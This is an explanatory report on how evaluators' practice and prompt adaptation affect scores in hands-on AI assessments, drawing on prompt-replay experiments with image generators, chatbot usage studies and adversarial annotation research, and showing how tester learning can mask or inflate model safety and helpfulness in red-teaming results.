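# Separating Evaluator Learning from Model Reliability in Hands-On AI Assessments

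## What does a hands-on AI assessment measure, and how can the tester's learning change the result?

In a hands-on AI assessment, people interact with an AI system, and the result depends on what they type as well as on the model. The systems are mostly large language models, which generate text in reply to a typed request, or prompt. Developers also score these models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that a computer submits to every model in the same wording. Unlike benchmarks, hands-on assessments involve a person who has to decide what to ask, notice a bad answer and try again, and who can get better with practice. If a score changes between the first and last day of testing, the model, the tester or both may have changed.

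In helpfulness testing, people try to get useful work out of a model. *Research-Oriented Human-Centric Evaluation for Foundation Models* (2025) describes one such test. Current and former postgraduate students chose tasks suited to their academic background, worked on each in free conversation with a model for up to 20 minutes, and then rated it. For each language and type of task, the same five evaluators tried every model.

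In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model produce harmful or forbidden results. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model fails. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that red-teaming began as a way to find and describe weaknesses. Teams now routinely use the rate to claim that one system is safer than another, or that a fix worked.

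An uplift study is an experiment that compares what people can do with and without an AI system. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) note that a red-teaming exercise stops once harmful text appears, without testing whether anyone could use it. They recommend testing people alone with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI alone, and the two together. Their main measure is performance with AI divided by performance without it, so 1 means no gain and 5 means performance is five times as high. The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the UK AI Safety Institute applies it to harmful tasks, while OpenAI has used it for changes between model versions. In this report, it also covers harmless tasks, and the effect can be zero or negative.

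### Where a score comes from

The score in any of these tests depends on the model, the tester, the task and chance. Chance matters because models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next.

The tester can greatly affect the result. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) paid online workers to answer 396 multiple-choice questions from a standard benchmark with the help of a chatbot. Each worker used either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, both released in 2024. When the researchers gave the questions directly to the models, GPT-4o's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than Llama's. When workers used the models, the gap shrank to 9 points in one version of the study and 5 in another. Workers lowered accuracy by typing vaguer questions than the benchmark's, but they also caught some of the chatbot's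 mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes than GPT-4o.

*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) shows how much a comparison of two assistants can change when only the user's messages change. The experiment used simulated users, which are programs that learn from chat logs to write the human side of a conversation. With simulated users trained on one collection of logs, the gap between the two assistants was 10.4 points on one benchmark and 11.4 on another. With a different collection, the gaps between the same assistants were 0.6 and 4.0 points. No people took part, so these figures don't measure how much human testers differ from one another.

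In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) use a statistical model that treats each result as a joint product of the person, the AI, the difficulty of the question and moment-to-moment fluctuations in the person. In data from 667 people, skill at working with an AI was distinct from skill at solving problems alone. A team that picks testers only for subject expertise may therefore know little about how well those testers will work with a chatbot.

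### How a score can rise while the model stays the same

A raw score from a hands-on test mixes evaluator learning with model reliability. Evaluator learning is a lasting change, caused by practice, in how well a tester gets a wanted result from a model. Model reliability is how consistently a model gives an acceptable result when the input and conditions stay fixed. (Statisticians also use "reliability" for something different, the sampling variation of a measurement.)

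Suppose a tester gets an acceptable result in 40% of attempts during the first hour and 60% during the third, even though the model hasn't changed. This can happen if the model succeeds on 30% of the tester's vague prompts and 70% of the specific ones, and the share of specific prompts rises from one quarter in the first hour to three quarters in the third.

- First hour: 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 70% = 40%
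- Third hour: 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 70% = 60%

The model's reliability on each type of prompt is constant, so the whole rise comes from the change in the mix of prompts. Someone who saw only the two totals could not distinguish this from an update that raised success on every prompt by 20 points.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) expresses the difference between two models' scores as the sum of a performance effect, the difference on the same prompts, and a composition effect, which comes from people sending the two models different prompts. The same arithmetic works for one model tested at two times. In the example, the performance effect is zero and the composition effect is 20 points.

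Now suppose the tester wants something the model ought to refuse. Each success for the tester is a failure for the model, so when practice raises the attack success rate from 40% to 60%, the model looks less safe in red-teaming, though the same practice would make it look better in a helpfulness test. Practice can also hide a real improvement. If the developer adds a safeguard before the third hour that cuts success by 20 points on every prompt, the practised tester scores 40% again, and the safeguard appears to have had no effect.

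A helpfulness score can also fall as people get to know a model, because those who find it good may ask more of it. Li illustrates this with invented figures for two email-writing models. Both produce a usable draft of a routine email 90% of the time, but the better model's drafts are excellent far more often, and an excellent draft encourages the user to try a difficult email next. On difficult emails, the better model succeeds 70% of the time and the weaker one 30%. In the second round, 80 of the better model's 90 requests are difficult, compared with only 10 of the weaker model's. Over both rounds, the weaker model has the higher success rate, 86.7% to 81.1%, although it does no better on routine emails and worse on difficult ones. Li's users show prompt adaptation, which means they change their prompts in response to how a particular model behaves, without necessarily becoming more skilled.

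### Four kinds of learning

What testers pick up with practice differs in how far it carries over. The table gives the general tendency; individual cases will vary.

| What the tester learns | Example | Use with another model | Use on another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| General prompting skill | Supplying context, asking for a revision | High | High |
| One model's habits | Which wordings lead to a refusal | Low, and can mislead | Often high |
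| Familiarity with the task | What the graders accept as a complete answer | High | Low |
| Subject knowledge | Which step of a laboratory procedure tends to fail | High | High within the subject |

General prompting skill includes knowing basic things about what a model can do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that people in laboratory studies may not know that they can upload photographs of an experiment and ask for help with it. Practice seems to matter in everyday use as well. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that more experienced users were more likely to get successful responses.

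*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) provides the best evidence on habits, drawing on about 140,000 chat sessions by 7,955 people in 2023 and 2024. Users settled on ways of phrasing requests within a handful of sessions and mostly kept them, but began to experiment again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The study tracked wording and did not measure success, so it cannot show that the settled habits were good. Li notes that people in the habit of avoiding a task because an earlier model failed at it may never give it to the new one, and a short test will then miss any improvement on that task.

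Familiarity with the task is hard to separate from whatever else a study is trying to teach. *More than a Judge* (2026), a study of AI feedback in crowdsourced software testing, acknowledges that participants may have improved partly through doing several related tasks. Testers may also learn about the subject from the model itself. If a tester asks one chatbot about gene sequencing and then uses a second, the tester already knows what the first one explained, and some of the benefit of that knowledge is wrongly credited to the second.

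Testers do not necessarily improve with practice. In an experiment in *ComplLLM* (2026), people made decisions with the help of AI-generated signals, and their accuracy barely changed over the session. They did not write prompts, though, so the result is weak evidence about prompting skill. Changes in how people write prompts are also not always improvements. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025 and found that the later prompts more often left the requested action unstated. They infer that users had come to trust the system to work out what to do, but this change in style may or may not produce better answers.

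### What can look like learning

A rise from 40% to 60% has several possible explanations besides practice, and a fall does not show that nobody learned.

- Sampling variation. With 20 attempts in each hour (8 successes, then 12), the standard error of the difference is about 15 points, so luck could easily explain the rise. With 200 attempts in each hour it is about 5 points, and luck becomes a poor explanation. Both figures assume independent attempts, which is optimistic for one person working in one chat.
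- Earlier turns in the chat. A model's response can depend on the whole conversation so far. The tenth message may succeed because the first nine supplied useful background.
- Product memory. Some chat products store information about a user and feed it into later conversations, so even a new chat may not be a fresh start.
- Unannounced model updates. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies. One, who was preparing a cybersecurity study, described a model that began refusing far more requests under the same name.
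- Growing familiarity or high expectations, where the score is the tester's own rating. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every condition came to see a chatbot as more competent over successive sessions. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' evaluations reflected their expectations more than the model's performance.
- Fatigue, which works in the other direction and can cancel out learning. For *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), researchers limited raters to 60 ratings a session, told them to take breaks and varied the order of the material.

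### First-use, practised and best obtainable performance

Whether a tester's learning distorts the result depends on the question the assessment is meant to answer. If the question is how well people do once they know a model, the learning should count toward the result, and results from the first hour are misleading.

First-use performance is what people achieve with a model before they have practised on it. A company about to release a chatbot to the public needs this figure to judge whether newcomers will manage without instructions. In the running example, the best estimate is the 40% from the first hour, although that hour includes some practice.

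An employer choosing a model for staff who will use it every day has more reason to care about practised performance, which is what people achieve after a stated amount of practice. The 60% is an estimate of practised performance at three hours. Evaluators need to state the amount because labels such as "experienced user" are imprecise. Zhu and colleagues argue that two people with six months' use may have learned quite different things.

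Best obtainable performance is what the most skilled and persistent users can get from a model. It matters most to a developer deciding whether safeguards are strong enough for release, since one capable attacker may be enough to get past them and can publish whatever works. Neither the 40% nor the 60% figure estimates it. Most of the experts interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* thought participants in safety tests of maximal capability should be trained in AI tools or already know them well.

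Researchers do not always say which of these they intend to measure. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that studies often conflate how well people can use AI for a task today with how well they would do if a developer released the model and they then spent a few years improving. Another expected little uplift for a complete novice, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about AI.

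The choice also determines which data to keep. Online experimenters often discard data from an early "burn-in" period, while users adjust. Li shows that this helps when measuring long-run performance, but removes the most useful data when comparing two models on the same prompts, because early on the users of both models are still typing much the same things. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly argue that a red team must first define the underlying quantity that its measured rate is meant to estimate. They liken the common mistake to a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. Comparing a tester's first hour on one model with the third hour on another is the same kind of mistake.

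### The same testers or separate groups

In a within-subject design, researchers measure each person under every condition, so the same testers try both model A and model B. Differences in skill between testers largely cancel out because each tester is compared with themselves. The drawback is that testers bring what they learn on the first model to the second. *A Retrieval-Augmented Automated Stakeholder for Requirements Elicitation Education* (2026) lists order, learning and fatigue as threats to the experiment in which participants tried both conditions, and acknowledges that some of the effect may remain. Researchers can give different testers the models in different orders (counterbalancing), which spreads the practice more evenly between the models.

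In a between-subject design, each person works under only one condition. Nothing can carry over from one model to another during the study, but the two groups may differ in skill by chance, so researchers usually need more people to detect the same difference.

ChatBench uses both designs to measure how much a chatbot helps. Some workers answered each question alone and then again with the chatbot. Others used the chatbot from the start, and the researchers compared them with different workers who had answered the same questions alone. Chang and colleagues used both designs because they suspected that a solo attempt would change how people then used the AI. The gap between GPT-4o and Llama was 5 points when workers had tried the question first and 9 points when they had not. This 4-point difference fits their suspicion but may be due to chance.

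Even when separate groups test each model, people in each group keep learning to use their model throughout the session. A one-hour test therefore compares two models during people's first hour of use, and it can favour whichever one people learn to use faster.

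## How much do people improve at prompting, and how much of the score is due to them?

People adapt their prompts to the model they are using, and this can explain a large part of the difference between two models' scores. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments in which 3,750 participants wrote nearly 37,000 prompts. The different prompts written by a newer model's users accounted for about half of its advantage in one task, but only about 7% in the other. Evidence that people keep improving over weeks or months is much weaker, and a study that followed about 12,000 chatbot users found that individuals barely changed.

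### Copying a picture

In the first experiment, in December 2023, participants tried to reproduce a target picture by describing it to an image generator. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of 15 pictures and one of three versions of OpenAI's image generator, which were DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, and DALL-E 3 with automatic rewriting of prompts. Participants did not know which version they had, and they had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts. The 20% who produced the closest pictures earned an $8 bonus on top of a $4 fee. The generators had no access to earlier prompts, so they could not use them to produce closer pictures.

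The prompts differed greatly in detail. One target was a photograph of a woman in a surgical mask carrying groceries. One participant mentioned her blond hair, mask, black gloves, white T-shirt and red basket. Another asked only for a stock photo of a woman in black gloves with groceries during the pandemic, and got a picture less like the target.

The researchers scored the pictures with CLIP, a neural network that converts each image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. A score of 1 means the two images' lists point in the same direction. The researchers generated ten pictures from each prompt and averaged the scores to reduce the effect of chance.

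DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher on average than DALL-E 2 users (95% confidence interval 0.0104 to 0.0224), a small gap of about 0.19 standard deviations. DALL-E 3 users also wrote 24% longer prompts, although nobody had told them that their model could handle more detail.

The researchers then used replay, which means submitting recorded prompts again. They gave the DALL-E 2 users' prompts to DALL-E 3, and the DALL-E 3 users' prompts to DALL-E 2. Write Q(3, 2) for the average score when DALL-E 3 receives prompts from DALL-E 2 users, and use the same notation for the other combinations. The gap between the two groups then splits into two terms:

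Q(3, 3) − Q(2, 2) = [Q(3, 2) − Q(2, 2)] + [Q(3, 3) − Q(3, 2)]

The first bracket is the model effect, the gain from giving the same prompts to a better model. It came to 0.0084, or 51% of the gap. The second is the prompting effect, the gain on DALL-E 3 from using prompts that people wrote while working with it. It came to 0.0079, or 48%. The percentages do not add up to 100 because the researchers estimated each effect separately. Li's performance and composition effects divide a score difference the same way.

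The split was still nearly even, at 54% and 45%, when the researchers measured similarity with DreamSim, which is designed to match human judgement more closely. But the estimate of the prompting effect is imprecise. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, was 0.024. The corresponding confidence interval is roughly 0.001 to 0.015, or 6% to 90% of the gap.

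### How the split depends on the comparison

The prompting effect also depends on which model receives the prompts. On DALL-E 2, the prompts from DALL-E 3 users scored only 0.0020 higher than those from DALL-E 2 users, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.56). The table gives the average score for each combination of user group and model, relative to DALL-E 2 users working with DALL-E 2.

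| | Prompts from DALL-E 2 users | Prompts from DALL-E 3 users |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted to DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0020 |
| Submitted to DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 | +0.0164 |

Jahani and colleagues' formula changes the model first and the prompts second. Changing the prompts first is just as legitimate, and gives a prompting effect of 0.0020 and a model effect of 0.0144, which attributes about 12% of the gap to the prompts. The estimates from the two orders differ by about 0.006. This difference is a gain that appears only when the newer prompts are used with the newer model, and arithmetic alone gives no basis for crediting it to either.

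Jahani and colleagues take the asymmetry to mean that extra detail helps only if the model is capable enough to use it. This is plausible, but the experiment is not strong evidence for it, because the confidence interval for the effect on DALL-E 2 runs from about −0.005 to 0.009 and overlaps widely with the interval for DALL-E 3.

The replay analysis compares people who used different models, not the same people early and late. If both groups' prompts improved equally because people learned how to describe a picture, the prompting effect would not include that improvement. The 48% is the share of the gap between the models that comes from people adapting differently to each. The share of a person's score that comes from practice could be larger or smaller.

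The prompting effect may also reflect effort rather than skill, since people who see good pictures may try harder. Jahani and colleagues give this explanation in their theoretical model. They write the quality of a result as Q = 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the AI model's capability, s the user's skill and x the effort put into prompting. If each unit of effort reduces the user's payoff by k, the best amount of effort is x* = ln(θs/k)/(θs). They conclude that a better AI model leads people to put in more effort.

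That conclusion does not follow from the formula under their assumptions. The best amount of effort rises with θ only while θs is less than about 2.7 times k, and they assume that k is close to zero. With s = 1 and k = 0.01, for example, doubling θ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the best effort from 7.8 to 4.6. A second version of the theory does predict more effort, but it is for tasks with no upper limit on quality, and picture copying has one. This problem does not affect the measured split, which does not depend on why people wrote differently.

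DALL-E 3 normally uses a language model, GPT-4, to rewrite each prompt before generating an image. For the main DALL-E 3 group, the researchers added a hidden instruction to leave the prompt alone, but GPT-4 still changed 59% of the prompts, mostly less heavily than usual. The two generators therefore often received slightly different versions of the same prompt, and some of the model effect may be due to GPT-4's editing. The third group used DALL-E 3 with the normal rewriting, and its advantage over DALL-E 2 was only 0.0069. The rewriting removed 58% of the benefit of the newer model, apparently by adding details that were not in the target.

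### Designing a logo

Jahani and colleagues ran a second experiment in mid-2025 with the same generators, interface and number of attempts, but no target. Participants instead designed a logo for an invented organisation, such as a family brewery in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley on its beer labels.

Because there was nothing to copy, the researchers needed another way to score the results. They showed pairs of logos to a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, and asked which better met the client's request. They then used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate a strength for each logo from nearly 21 million comparisons. In this model, the chance that one logo beats another depends on the difference between their strengths.

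DALL-E 3 users' logos were stronger by 0.81 on average, enough to win about 69% of comparisons against an average DALL-E 2 user's logo. In the replay, the model accounted for 0.748 of this, or 92.7%. The prompting effect was 0.058, or 7.2%, and not clearly different from zero (p = 0.101). By itself, it would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 51%. DALL-E 3 users again wrote prompts about 25% longer, but this time the extra words made little difference.

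Jahani and colleagues conclude that adaptation matters much less for open-ended tasks than for tasks with a fixed goal, but their percentages exaggerate the contrast. Measured in standard deviations, the prompting effect was 0.10 for copying and 0.05 for logos, while the model effect was 0.08 for copying and 0.52 for logos. The share due to prompting fell mainly because DALL-E 3 was so much better than DALL-E 2 at logos. The difference between the two prompting effects could be due to chance, and standard deviations from such different scales allow only a rough comparison.

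The choice of judge may matter too. The researchers tried to check GPT-4.1 nano's judgements against human ratings of about 19,000 pairs, but the raters often disagreed so much that their ratings could not serve as a standard. If the model ranks a polished image above one that fits the client's brief, its judgements will depend more on the image generator than on the person who wrote the prompt.

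The logo result is still useful for comparing two models. When one model is far better than the other, differences in how people prompt are unlikely to reverse the ranking. These differences matter most when the models perform similarly, as they did in the copying task.

### From the first attempt to the tenth

The change over the ten attempts comes closer to measuring the effect of practice. In the copying task, scores rose by an average of 0.0011 per attempt for DALL-E 2 users (p = 0.0004) and 0.0021 for DALL-E 3 users. The difference between these rates was also statistically significant (p = 0.023). From the first attempt to the tenth, DALL-E 2 users gained about 0.010 and DALL-E 3 users about 0.019. The DALL-E 3 users' gain was slightly larger than the average gap between the models.

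At these rates, comparing people at different stages of practice could misstate the difference between models. On the fitted trend lines, DALL-E 3 leads DALL-E 2 by 0.012 at the first attempt and 0.021 at the tenth. Comparing first attempts on DALL-E 3 with tenth attempts on DALL-E 2 would shrink the lead to about 0.002, while comparing tenth attempts on DALL-E 3 with first attempts on DALL-E 2 would inflate it to about 0.031. A team risks underrating a new model when it compares experienced users' results on an old model with their first attempts on the new one, although some of their practice will carry over and reduce the error.

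The first attempt also provides a rough check on the replay analysis. Participants did not know which generator they had and could not adapt to it before seeing any of its pictures, so the gap at that point should come entirely from the model. It was 0.012 on the fitted line, compared with 0.0084 from replay. The two figures are compatible, given a margin of error of about 0.007, but judging by the first attempt, the model's share of the average gap may be nearer three quarters than half.

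Scores in the logo task showed no clear trend. DALL-E 2 users' scores rose by 0.005 per attempt, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.43). DALL-E 3 users may have improved slightly faster, but the evidence for a difference is weak (p = 0.099).

Even in the copying task, not all of the rise is evaluator learning, because evaluator learning has to be a lasting change. Each participant worked on a single picture, and by the tenth attempt they had seen nine results and knew which features the generator kept missing. That knowledge may not help with a different picture, and no participant tried one.

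Part of the rise also comes from an early mistake. Scores dipped at the second attempt, when many prompts referred back to the first, which the generator did not retain. Most people had understood this by the third attempt. The early dip makes the fitted line steeper, so the trend somewhat overstates how much people's descriptions improved.

Participants also tended to stay closer to a prompt, and to write slightly more, after it happened to produce an unusually good picture. The researchers could identify these lucky results because they had generated many pictures from each prompt, but participants couldn't know that the same prompt would usually do worse. A tester who adopts a wording after one good answer may likewise be mistaking luck for a better prompt.

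Jahani and colleagues also compared each person's first attempt with their best and found an improvement in every group, which they interpret as learning. This comparison is much less informative than the trend, because a tester's best result after several tries will usually beat the first even if the tester has learned nothing. If ten attempts are equally good on average, one of the last nine will be the best nine times out of ten.

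### What people change in their prompts

DALL-E 3 users wrote longer prompts in the copying task than DALL-E 2 users, and the extra words seem to have been mostly description, since nouns and adjectives made up a similar share of the prompts in both groups (48% for DALL-E 3 and 49% for DALL-E 2). The more successful participants tended to revise their previous prompt instead of starting again, but after a poor result, a moderate change worked better than a very small one.

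In the 2023 experiment, people who said they used generative AI a lot did worse on average than those who said they used it little, as did frequent programmers. Participants reported their own experience and the researchers did not assign it at random, but the results are a reason not to assume that frequent users are skilled testers.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023), in *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, examined what people change in their prompts when no researcher has set the task. They collected prompts that users of the image generator Midjourney had posted in a public channel over about five weeks in early 2023, and grouped them into threads, each containing one person's attempts at one image. Most threads had only one or two prompts, so to follow changes over ten attempts they used the 645 threads that had at least ten.

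Prompts in these threads became longer and grammatically more complex. They also included more repeated words and more "magic words", the researchers' term for phrases such as "8K" and "highly detailed" that are popular with users but add little information about the scene. Later prompts were also more predictable, as measured by a language model.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer two explanations. People may see the image, realise they left out something important, and add it. Or they may learn which style of language Midjourney responds to and start writing that way. The greater length and complexity fit the first explanation, and the magic words and repetition fit the second. The predictability could support either, since longer texts are often more predictable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think both processes occur but do not estimate how much each contributes.

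That doesn't show how much of the change would carry over to another model. Remembering to mention the colour of a coat helps with any image generator, but adding "8K" may help only with Midjourney.

The changes in wording were small, and the trends do not show whether the images improved. The researchers found that users were more likely to request a larger copy of an image, a sign that they liked it, when the prompt was longer or had more magic words. But a classifier that saw only the prompt predicted these requests with just 58% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

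They also report that short prompts grew and long ones shrank until both reached a similar length, and suggest that users were converging on a good range. This is weaker evidence because they sorted the threads by whether the last prompt was longer than the first, which tends to put short first prompts in one group and long ones in the other even if lengths vary at random.

### Do long-standing users get better results?

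Anthropic (2026) has data on a much longer period of use. It compared people who had signed up for its Claude chatbot at least six months earlier with newer users, using conversations from one week in February 2026. The longer-term users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation.

They also used Claude for more work tasks and fewer personal ones, and some tasks are easier to complete than others. When Anthropic compared people only within the same narrow type of task, such as financial analysis of a particular company, the difference fell to about 3 points. When it also controlled for the model, the country and the kind of use, the difference was about 4 points.

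Anthropic suggests that people may learn by using Claude, but acknowledges other explanations. People who signed up early may have been more technically skilled from the start. Disappointed users may also have quit before the week of the study, leaving only the more successful users in the long-standing group.

Departures alone could produce a difference of this size. Suppose that half of new users succeed in 60% of their conversations and half in 80%, for an average of 70%. Nobody improves, but over six months 60% of the first group and only 10% of the second leave. Of every 100 people who signed up, 20 remain from the first group and 45 from the second, and the average success rate of these 65 is about 74%. Controlling for task type would not remove this difference if the two groups did the same tasks.

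The measure of success is also a problem, because Claude itself judged whether each conversation succeeded. When a user states a goal clearly, it is easier to judge that Claude has met it, even if the answer is no better. Anthropic's figures are consistent with learning, but they come from different people observed at one time, so they cannot show that anyone improved.

### Following the same users over time

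In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed individuals over time, which avoided the problem of comparing different people. They studied about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. To leave out existing users, they excluded anyone who had had a conversation with it in the previous three months. They divided each person's active days into four equal parts and compared the first with the last.

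Individuals changed very little. Their task completion rate rose by 0 to 2%, and the complexity of their messages, measured by sentence length, rose by 6 to 10%. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. Heavy users completed more tasks and wrote more complex messages, but they had done so from the beginning. A study that compared only the two groups could easily have concluded that heavy use had made people better.

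The behaviour of Copilot's users as a whole changed about three times as much as that of individual users. Most of the change came from new users, who behaved differently from earlier ones. Šekrst and Karlić found that ChatGPT prompts shifted by 14.9 percentage points towards leaving the requested action unstated. New users could also account for most of that shift, because Šekrst and Karlić did not follow the same people over time.

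The near-zero result for task completion is less certain than the size of the study suggests. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each task was complete. When two people labelled a sample of conversations, they agreed only 62% of the time. GPT-4o-mini often chose "incomplete" when the user had no definite task and had typed only a greeting, so Hicke and Tomlinson treat completion partly as a measure of how concrete the task was. Errors of this kind could hide a modest improvement, but they should also have blurred the differences between light and heavy users, which were still clear.

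Many Copilot users also had little reason to improve. Simple factual questions, for which almost any wording works, made up 62% of tasks at the start of the period and 49% at the end. Heavy users' completion rate was 19 percentage points higher than light users' on summarising tasks, but less than 4 points higher on factual lookups. An average over all tasks may hide learning on the harder ones.

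The phrasing habits that Zhu and colleagues found in public chat logs were also narrow. The average person settled on only two to four ways of making a request, but kept bringing new kinds of task at a steady rate. If practice had led everyone towards one best way to write a prompt, people's phrasing might have converged, but it did not.

People tended to keep their early wording. Those who wrote "please" in one of their first five sessions used it in 29% of later sessions, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the first few sessions shape later habits, but people who already had the habit of saying "please" would produce the same pattern. Their statistical model allows for differences between people, but it cannot fully separate these two explanations.

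These results don't rule out other kinds of improvement. Zhu and colleagues looked only at the first message of each conversation and excluded any background material in it. A person could use the same opening phrase for a year while getting much better at choosing what to paste in, spotting errors and asking for corrections. The study's data come from WildChat, a collection of logs from a free service whose users, according to Hicke and Tomlinson, most resemble Copilot's heaviest users.

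### Why practice may matter more in a test than in everyday use

The copying experiment and the Copilot study give quite different impressions of how readily people improve, and one likely reason is feedback. Zhu and colleagues point out that a chatbot gives a plausible answer to almost anything, so a user with a mediocre prompt may never find out that a better one was possible. In the copying task, the target stayed on the screen beside the latest attempt, and people could earn money by getting closer to it.

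Many hands-on assessments are more like the copying task, because testers have a definite goal, try repeatedly to reach it and can often see whether they have succeeded. The small changes among Copilot users are therefore weak evidence that testers will not improve during an assessment. The rise over ten attempts is more relevant, although it comes from one task with image generators that are now several years old.

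There is also some evidence from text models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the scores of people with access to language models rose over time on most of the tests, while those of people without access stayed largely the same. Better prompting could explain this, but so could biology that participants learned from the models' answers, or more time to work with the models.

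## Do red-teamers get better at making models fail, and what does that do to safety scores?

Red-teamers probably improve with practice, but the evidence is limited. The clearest rise in attack success against an unchanged model comes from 43 questions in a 2022 study. If testers improve between versions of a model, the attack success rate can stay flat or rise while the model gets safer.

### Early evidence, 2020 to 2022

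The most direct evidence is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns models far weaker than today's chatbots. These older models answered questions about a passage or sorted text into categories. Testers called adversarial annotators wrote examples meant to cause mistakes, and developers could then use those examples as training data. An annotator succeeded, as a red-teamer does, by getting the model to fail.

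Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe their own experience as annotators in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*. They wrote 100 questions to fool a reading model that stayed the same throughout. When one annotator worked alone, the share of questions that fooled the model rose from 0% in the first session to 44%, 50% and 61% in the next three.

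Chance could easily produce this apparently steady rise. The increase from 0.44 to 0.61 has a standard error of nearly 0.2, because the four sessions produced only 43 questions that the platform scored correctly. Judging from the published rates, no more than about six of those came from the first session.

Sessions with two annotators showed no clear trend, at 0.57, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.62. Romero Diaz and colleagues suggest this may be because the pairs changed from session to session. The pairs also started high, possibly because their members had already practised in other sessions.

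In part, the annotators learned how the scoring worked. The platform accepted an answer if enough of its words matched the annotator's answer, and the annotators noticed that this rule let some wrong answers through. They then wrote questions with the rule in mind. This kind of practice can change a score without making anyone better at finding a model's weaknesses.

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) describes a much larger test that ran for 20 rounds. Crowdworkers read a short paragraph and wrote statements that either followed from it or did not. They earned a bonus when the model misjudged a statement and other people confirmed the right answer. One group faced the same model in every round, and the group's success rate stayed roughly constant.

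This doesn't show that individuals failed to learn, because the group of workers changed between rounds. The unchanged model was tested by 104 people, but each round had only about 55 tasks, so at most about half of these people could have written statements in any one round. Wallace and colleagues attribute the variation between rounds to different workers having different success rates, and they don't report how any one worker's rate changed.

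Workers can improve a lot while the average success rate stays flat from round to round. Suppose every worker takes part in two consecutive rounds, fooling the model 20% of the time in the first and 40% in the second. If half the workers in each round are new, every round averages 30%, even though each worker's success rate doubles.

A second group in the same study faced a model that the researchers retrained after each round. The group's success rate fell, even though its statements became grammatically more complex. Statements written for the unchanged model didn't become more complex, so workers seem to have responded to the stronger models, but not enough to keep up.

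In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had 20 trained annotators write about 40,000 entries over four months to trick a model that detects hate speech. The researchers retrained the model between rounds, and the share of entries that tricked it fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three. They report that the annotators became more skilled over the same period and warn that the falling rate may understate the model's improvement.

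The procedure changed during the study, however. From the second round on, half of the entries were edited versions of other entries, and annotators wrote these without seeing how the model responded. This may explain part of the initial drop. In the second round, the researchers also gave annotators advice on likely weaknesses, which probably raised their success rate. They later banned a repetitive shortcut that some annotators had used to succeed more often, which probably lowered the rate.

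Vidgen and colleagues also tested each version of the model on stored entries from every round. The table shows the scores out of 100, on a measure that weights hateful and non-hateful entries equally.

| Version of the model | Round 1 entries | Round 2 entries | Round 3 entries | Round 4 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Second | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Third | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
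| Fourth | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The third and fourth versions perform almost equally well on the same entries, which fits the flat success rate between the last two rounds. The second version was not trained on data from rounds 2, 3 or 4, and its score falls slightly from each of these rounds to the next, as one would expect if the annotators were getting better.

The first version, which had no training data from any of the four rounds, instead did worst on the entries from round 1, even though annotators were least experienced then. They had written those entries while working against that version. Much of what they learned may therefore have been specific to the model they were working against, although the researchers also changed the kind of content they asked for.

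### How learning hides progress

An attack success rate depends on the testers' skill relative to the model's strength, so the three results below do not conflict. The lone annotator in 2022 faced an unchanged model, so any gain in skill could raise the rate. In Wallace and colleagues' study, the model also stayed the same, but newcomers may have offset the gains of returning workers. In Vidgen and colleagues' study, the annotators improved, but the model improved faster.

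Testing successive model versions with the same team is like the third case, except that the model may not improve faster than the team. The invented figures below show the attack success rate for each combination of team experience and model version.

| Team's experience | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Second month | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Third month | 70% | 60% | 50% |

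If the team tests version 1 in the first month, version 2 in the second and version 3 in the third, it records a 50% success rate each time. The developer may conclude that the two updates achieved nothing, even though each cut the success rate by 10 points at any given level of team experience. Retesting version 1 in the third month would show the improvement, because the team would succeed 70% of the time, compared with 50% against version 3. If the team learned faster, the recorded rate would rise from month to month, and the safer versions would look more dangerous.

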